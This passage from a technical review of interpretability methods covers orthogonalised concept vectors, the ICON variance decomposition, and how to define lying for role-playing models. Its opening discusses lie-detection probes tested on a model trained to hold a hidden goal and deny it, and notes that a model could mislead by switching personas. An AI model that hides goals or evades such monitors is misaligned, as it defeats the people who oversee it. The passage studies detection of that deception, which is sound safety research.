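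They took a probe trained on this data and tested it on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Other researchers had trained one model to have that goal, so its denials were lies, while the other model's were honest. The probe's AUROC was 0.995, and at a threshold set on other data it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is strong evidence that a probe can use more than the text. However, the two models had different training and may differ in other ways, so the test doesn't completely isolate lying. The probe was also a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, so the result doesn't show that lying has a single linear direction.

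### Whose belief counts

When a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, it contradicts the default assistant's view but not the persona's. The two definitions of a lie, as a statement the assistant would reject or as one the persona would reject, give opposite labels to every answer in the persona dataset, so a probe's AUROCs under them must add up to 1. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.171 under the first definition and a respectable 0.829 under the second.

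Von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant's belief over the persona's for safety reasons. A user gets the same false medical advice whether or not the model is playing a character who believes it. Using the persona's belief would also leave a loophole. Al Zami and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that a model could mislead someone by switching to an ignorant persona, without any persona lying.

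The argument for defining lying by the persona's belief is that lying normally means saying something the speaker thinks is false. An actor who plays a medieval physician and recommends bleeding isn't lying, and a monitor that flagged every such line would be useless for fiction or teaching. On this view, low scores under the shared persona prompt and on the test with Nora may be correct. The failures on compliance are still failures under either definition, because no persona is involved.

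Whether a role-playing model believes what it says depends partly on the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared falsehoods that historical figures would have believed with falsehoods they would have rejected. Under a persona prompt, a truth probe still classified both kinds as false, though it marked down the believed ones less. Further training on in-character answers moved the believed falsehoods only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one, and when challenged, the model defended them only 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training moved them 12% of the way, and the model defended them 62% of the time.

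For an ordinary persona prompt, this favours the assistant's belief, because the model still seems to treat the persona's claims as false. After deeper training, the model may no longer hold the original assistant's beliefs. The argument is partly circular, however, because the truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. The behavioural tests give some independent support.

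Researchers may not have to settle the question before building a probe. The persona dataset contains only statements on which truth and the persona's belief disagree, but Sturgeon and colleagues wrote statements covering all four combinations of true or false today and believed or rejected by the persona. In their data, the direction separating believed from rejected falsehoods was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). If the two directions are also nearly perpendicular when a model answers in character, one probe could detect statements that contradict the assistant's belief and another could detect statements that contradict the persona's.

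## Corrections for concepts that remain correlated

Sturgeon and colleagues could separate truth from a persona's beliefs because they wrote statements for all four combinations of the two. Researchers often can't get every combination. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits used in many of these studies, beards and neckties appear almost only on men. Two recent methods work with such data as it is. One moves the directions for different concepts further apart. The other, called ICON, measures all the labelled concepts together and determines which of them to attribute their shared variation to.

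### Pushing directions apart

Erogullari and colleagues fit the concept activation vectors (CAVs) for all concepts together instead of one at a time. They minimise

loss = L_CAV + α·L_orth, where L_orth = ‖C·Cᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the ordinary Pattern-CAV loss. Minimizing it alone gives the difference of class means for each concept. C holds one CAV per row, scaled to length 1, so C·Cᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each vector's similarity with itself. L_orth is the sum of the squared cosines between different CAVs, which is zero when they are all perpendicular.

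The weight α balances the two terms. The CAVs don't change when α = 0, and when α is very large they become perpendicular but no longer point towards their concepts. A second weight, β, can raise the penalty for chosen pairs, to focus the correction on the concepts most likely to be mixed.

The researcher's 2,000 dog photographs show why this can work. Her "dog" CAV is u + 0.65v, and by the same formula her "leash" CAV is v + 0.69u. The cosine between the two CAVs is 0.93, although u and v are perpendicular. If the penalty rotates the CAVs apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular, they end up within one degree of u and v.

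The result is this good because the two vectors contained about equal amounts of each other's concept. Suppose instead that half the people in a set of portraits are men, a fifth of the men wear neckties and none of the women do. The "necktie" CAV then contains 0.56 of "male", but the "male" CAV contains only 0.2 of "necktie". Turning both vectors equally leaves the "necktie" CAV with 0.16 of "male" and the "male" CAV with −0.16 of "necktie".

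The penalty made the CAVs for CelebA's 40 attributes almost perfectly perpendicular in both networks that Erogullari and colleagues tested. In most runs, the average AUROC rose at first, then fell and levelled off slightly lower. When they varied α over twenty orders of magnitude in one network, values between 0.0001 and 1 gave the best combination of perpendicular CAVs and high AUROC. Larger values reduced AUROC sharply.

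The averages hide differences between concepts. Every CAV in the network they examined closely became more perpendicular to the rest, but AUROC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair". It rose for some attributes and fell for others, both among those associated with men and among those associated with women.

They also generated synthetic birds from the FunnyBirds dataset, giving 70% of the birds with a given beak one particular tail and the rest one of two other tails. Here too the CAVs became nearly perpendicular with little loss of AUROC. Because the researchers generated the birds, they could also have changed a tail and checked whether the "beak" CAV still responded. And since the data contained every combination of beak and tail, they could have compared the new CAVs with CAVs from balanced birds.

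### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Steering tests more directly whether a CAV also encodes other concepts. Erogullari and colleagues used a generative model that encodes a portrait as a list of numbers and draws a new portrait when the list is altered. When they shifted these numbers along the ordinary "necktie" CAV, the new portraits had neckties, but also moustaches and eyeglasses. The orthogonalised CAV added neckties without the moustaches and eyeglasses. They show this in only a few examples, so it is unclear how often the correction works.

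Their other steering test measured the answers of a network trained to recognise blond hair. They gave the network a shortcut by adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and only 0.5% of the others. They also pasted a white box onto 50% of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of those without. After training, they removed the timestamp's direction from the activations and tested the network on clean portraits and on portraits that all had a timestamp.

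Without correction, the network did well on clean portraits and poorly on stamped ones. Removing the ordinary CAV slightly improved accuracy on stamped portraits but greatly reduced it on clean ones. Removing the orthogonalised CAV gave good accuracy on both.

The formula for a difference of means may explain why the ordinary CAV did so much harm. If 15% of the portraits show blond hair, the "timestamp" CAV contains 0.4 of the box and 0.84 of blond hair. Removing this CAV therefore also removes much of the information the network needs for its task.

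This is the best evidence for the method, because it depends on the network's behavior rather than on the angles the method is designed to change. It may also be an easy case, since a pasted timestamp looks nothing like blond hair and the network probably stores the two along nearly perpendicular directions.

The comparison was also only with Pattern-CAVs, which absorb correlated concepts more readily than classifier weights do. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of CAV, none with a penalty for overlap. In one test, a small classifier told men from women in CelebA using the activations of DINOv2, a large image network. The researchers removed the CAVs of 39 other attributes one at a time and measured the change in accuracy on portraits that lacked the attribute. Removing a Pattern-CAV changed accuracy by 15.3 percentage points on average, compared with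 0.02 points for the weights of a support vector machine.

Part of the reason may be that classifier weights remove less of the target concept. In another test, Zaigrajew and colleagues added watermarks that made a network misclassify photographs, then removed the watermark's CAV. With the Pattern-CAV, 11% of the lost accuracy was still missing in one case and 19% in another, compared with 39% and 69% with the support vector machine. They didn't test orthogonalised CAVs, so it isn't clear whether orthogonalising combines the strengths of both methods or only improves on a weak baseline.

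### Whether the network's own directions are perpendicular

Perpendicular CAVs are correct only if the network stores the concepts along perpendicular directions. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) studied a related method, principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions without using labels. They proved that it recovers the true concepts if the concepts are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and lie along perpendicular directions, and they call the last condition strong.

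Concept directions have good reasons to overlap. Small networks learn shared directions from correlated data, and some concepts contain others. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 between general concepts and more specific ones, such as "mammal" and "dog". Forcing these two to be perpendicular would remove from "dog" whatever dogs share with other mammals. CelebA also has mutually exclusive labels, such as "no beard" and "goatee", which a network might sensibly store as near opposites.

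Suppose the network stores dogs and leashes along directions with a cosine of 0.5. Balanced photographs would give the correct CAVs, but the penalty would turn each one 15 degrees away from its true direction. Steering along the new "dog" CAV would add the dog concept and subtract about a quarter as much of the leash concept. With the same penalty, the researcher's unbalanced photographs would give almost the same CAVs, so she couldn't tell from the result whether the original similarity came from her photographs or from the network.

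Angles also depend on how a layer scales its activations. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If a network doubles the first entry and the next layer halves the weight on it, the output stays the same, but the cosine between the vectors becomes 0.6. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) therefore measures angles in language models after adjusting for the covariance of the representation. Concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular under that measure, but they needn't be under the ordinary dot product that L_orth uses. A layer may also have too few dimensions for every concept to have its own perpendicular direction, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates with three concepts in two dimensions. A layer with hundreds of dimensions has enough for forty perpendicular CAVs, but the network may also store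 many features that nobody labelled.

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, tried to separate the two sources of overlap. They labelled photographs of objects with 256 concepts and trained a small network on top of a frozen image-and-text model. The root-mean-square cosine between the concepts' difference-of-means directions was 0.171. Regressing the same representations on all 256 labels at once, which controls for the labelled co-occurrences, lowered this to 0.111. Random directions in a space of that size would give about 0.06. So co-occurrence in the data accounted for much of the overlap, but some of it seems to come from the representation itself, unless unlabelled concepts caused it.

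They then tested how well the directions combine by adding up ten of them and searching for the photograph with those ten attributes. The right photograph was among the top five 57.5% of the time with the regression directions, 65.7% with the closest perpendicular set, and 72.8% when they retrained the small network to separate the concepts. Using perpendicular directions helped even though the representation overlapped, but it improved the results only about half as much as retraining did.

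Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC to check that a CAV still points in the right direction. This rules out the worst outcome, in which the penalty produces arbitrary perpendicular vectors, but it can't show that a CAV matches the network's own direction for the concept, because many directions in a large layer can rank images equally well.

A change in AUROC is also hard to interpret when the test images contain the same correlations as the other data. The CAV for "young" may have lost part of the concept, or it may have lost a correlated cue such as grey hair, which would be an improvement. In Zhou and Gerych's study, differences of means detected the named concepts with an AUROC of 0.907, while the directions with much less overlap scored 0.868. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that detection scores did not predict how similar a CAV was to others or how much harm removing it did. Testing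 on images without the correlation would be more informative.

### Splitting a layer's variance

ICON measures how much of a layer's variation each concept explains, instead of working with the angles. Rane and colleagues start with two tables and scale every column to the same mean and variance. H contains the activations, with one row per input. C contains the labels of all the concepts for the same inputs, plus the outcome the network should predict, such as melanoma.

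The first step uses partial least squares, a method for finding what two tables have in common. It chooses two lists of weights, p and q, each of length 1, to

maximise covariance( H·p , C·q )

The result is a pattern of activation, h = H·p, that varies as closely as possible with some blend of concepts, C·q. In effect, p is a CAV for the blend. The method then subtracts what h explains from H and what C·q explains from C, and repeats the search on what remains. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of what the two tables share. The patterns h₁, h₂ and so on are uncorrelated, so their variances add up without overlap.

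The second step divides each pattern among the original concepts. It ranks them by their squared weights in q, then adds them to a regression one at a time, starting with the largest. Each concept gets credit for the variance it explains beyond those already in the regression:

importance of concept k = Σ gᵢ·(variance in hᵢ that k adds) / (total variance of the layer)

The sum runs over the patterns, and gᵢ converts the variance of a pattern into variance of the whole layer. The importances of all the concepts and the outcome, plus the unexplained share, add up to 1. A large unexplained share means that the auditor left out something important or that the network encodes a concept in a way a linear method can't capture.

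### Who gets the shared variance

Assigning credit one variable at a time in this way is an old statistical method, the Type I sum of squares. Groemping (2015) notes that the shares add up to the total explained variance even when the variables are correlated, but they depend on the order in which the variables are added. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this a "first come first serve system".

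Suppose that an activation equals c₁ + 0.8·c₂, where both concepts have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The activation's variance is 1 + 0.64 + 2·0.8·0.6 = 2.6, and its covariance with c₁ is 1 + 0.8·0.6 = 1.48. If we credit c₁ first, it explains 1.48²/2.6, or 84%, of the variance, which leaves 16% for c₂. If we credit c₂ first, it gets 75% and c₁ gets 25%. The table compares this activation with one that depends only on c₁, using the same correlation.

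| Rule | c₁ + 0.8·c₂: credit to c₁ | c₁ + 0.8·c₂: credit to c₂ | c₁ only: credit to c₁ | c₁ only: credit to c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept by itself | 84% | 75% | 100% | 36% |
| Strongest first (ICON) | 84% | 16% | 100% | 0% |
| Weakest first | 25% | 75% | 64% | 36% |
| Average over both orders | 54% | 46% | 82% | 18% |
| Only what no other concept explains | 25% | 16% | 64% | 0% |

ICON's rule assumes that the concept most strongly linked to a pattern is responsible for everything it shares with more weakly linked concepts. When the activation depends only on c₁, that assumption is correct, and ICON attributes nothing to c₂. The rule suits screening, where an auditor has dozens of correlated concepts and wants a short list to investigate.

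The Shapley method averages over all orders, which seems fairer because it doesn't favour any concept in advance. But it gives 18% to a concept that has no effect on the activation. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) criticises the method for this reason.

The same assumption can hide a concept that the network uses. In the first activation, c₂ has 80% of the effect of c₁ but gets less than a fifth as much credit. If the correlation were 0.95, it would get only 2% as much. The order of the concepts can also depend on a small difference in covariance. With a single activation, the weights in q are proportional to the covariances, which here are 1.48 and 1.40. If the effect of c₂ rose from 0.8 to slightly more than 1, the order would reverse and c₂ would get most of the credit.

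A high ICON score is therefore a reason to investigate a concept, but a low score isn't a reason to clear it if it correlates with a concept that scored high. Rane and colleagues chose the rule for screening, and they point out that the weights in q show which concepts share variance. An auditor can use those weights to treat correlated concepts as a group. If the concepts are perfectly correlated, she has to treat them that way, since estimating the importance of any one of them should be impossible, as *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues.

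### Tests with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small generated images of shapes. Only 15 of the 100 concepts they defined affected the images. Another 60 were merely correlated with one of those 15, at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They measured each concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that concept. They did this in 90 networks and gave every method the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

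As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that ICON gave to irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2, compared with 8 to 12 for linear probes. The researchers also compared each method's full list of importances with the true one, scoring the error from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. In the two hidden layers they examined, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, a simpler rule that counts only what no other concept explains did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. In the last hidden layer, the simpler rule needed about 5,000 images to match ICON, whose error levelled off at about 250 images.

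The simulation favours ICON's rule, however, because the 15 concepts that affect the images vary independently of each other. The irrelevant concepts correlate with these 15, so giving shared variance to the stronger concept is nearly always right. The networks never had to use two labelled concepts that correlate with each other, as in the c₁ + 0.8·c₂ example. The outcome did correlate with some concepts that the networks used, but the simulation still provides little evidence of how often ICON misses a concept.

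The experiment with the planted microscope lens has a similar gap. In the network trained without photographs of the lens, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, even on the strongly correlated audit photographs that had misled the linear probe. ICON also gave less than 1% to the timestamps, which were absent from the training photographs too.

To check that ICON could detect a real shortcut, Rane and colleagues trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma images with the lens from 0% to 90%. The accuracy that depended on the lens rose to 7 percentage points. At the output, the lens's share of the importance that ICON assigned to the artefacts and diagnoses rose from about 0 to 43%, but this is not a share of all the variation. In the two networks they compared in detail, about 80% or more of the variance remained unexplained at every hidden layer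 they reported.

But they audited all ten networks with photographs in which lens and melanoma correlated at only 0.30. They used the strongly correlated photographs only on the network trained without any images of the lens. So the experiment shows that ICON can avoid a false alarm under strong correlation and detect a shortcut under weak correlation. It doesn't show whether ICON would detect the shortcut under strong correlation, where it could attribute variance that comes from the lens to melanoma.

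### Two audits of brain scans

Nobody knows the true importance of each concept in real brain scans, so Rane and colleagues checked the results with other tests. They used 30 concepts, such as sex, income, body mass index and scanner settings, to audit two networks trained on scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

One network was used to distinguish middle-aged and older people who often binge-drink from those who never do. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON gave sex the largest share of any concept at the output, and binge-drinking status explained almost nothing more. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked binge-drinking status and several health-related concepts highly too, so its results didn't show whether the network had detected signs of drinking in the brain.

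The researchers then trained a new network on people selected so that sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was only 53.3%, so two thirds of the original advantage over guessing had disappeared. Sex and binge drinking correlated at about 0.23 in the original group. With equal numbers on each side, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, which is enough to explain the original network's 60% and supports the researchers' interpretation. The remaining 3.3 points above chance could come from a weak effect of drinking or from another confound.

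The other network estimated age, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in its output to age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked several other concepts highly. To decide between them, the researchers took the five concepts besides age that each method ranked highest, eight in all, and applied two tests:

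- In the resampling test, they selected one group in which the concept no longer correlated with age and another with the usual correlation, and compared the network's errors. If the network used the concept to estimate age, its error should be larger in the first group.
- In the conditional test, they checked whether the network's estimate still varied with the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts.

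| Concept | Probe score | ICON share | Change in error (years) | Dependence in the conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 0.360 | 0.0% | Not possible | Not found |
| Sex | 0.108 | 0.0% | −0.002 | Not found |
| Reaction time | 0.082 | 0.1% | +0.010 | Found |
| Household income | 0.072 | 0.0% | +0.024 | Not found |
| Blood pressure | 0.072 | 0.1% | +0.038 | Not found |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.007 | 0.1% | −0.031 | Found |
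| Date of scan | 0.001 | 0.4% | Not possible | Found |
| Scanner table position | 0.000 | 0.1% | −0.069 | Not found |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant. The conditional test found a dependence on exactly the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, and on none of the three that only the probe had picked out. This match is not quite clear-cut, because blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0065, with a limit of 0.0063) and household income was fairly close (p = 0.011).

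The conditional test also shares ICON's main weakness. Both set aside whatever a concept has in common with age, so neither would reveal whether a network used the concept as a substitute for age. The resampling test can reveal this, so its results are the better evidence that ICON was right about sex and income. But the researchers could not run that test for employment status, the concept that the probe ranked first.

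### Checks that both corrections need

Neither an orthogonalised CAV nor an ICON score establishes that a network uses a concept, so the researcher still has to intervene. She can do this with an orthogonalised CAV by removing its direction, as in the timestamp experiment. ICON is less convenient for this because its directions represent blends of concepts, and Rane and colleagues leave steering along them to future work.

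She also needs an independent way to judge the intervention. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a method that changes one concept while preserving the other information in a representation, and gradually made the concept and that information more dependent. The method scored perfectly throughout when judged with a classifier trained on the representations, but its error against the correct answers rose from 0.011 to 0.206. A probe trained on correlated data could similarly give a high score to an edit that changed the dog and the leash together.

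Retraining on balanced data, as in the binge-drinking study, shows how much of the accuracy depended on the correlation. But retraining produces a different network, which may have learned other features as well as losing the shortcut. The result is therefore more direct evidence about the data and the task than about the network being audited.

A researcher can also test the original network on data that lacks the correlation. She can photograph the missing combinations of dogs and leashes, or paste a timestamp onto any picture. When the data come from people, however, she can only select from those who took part. Rane and colleagues could not build a test group for employment status because some of the youngest age groups contained no retired people, so it is still unknown whether their network uses signs of retirement to estimate age.
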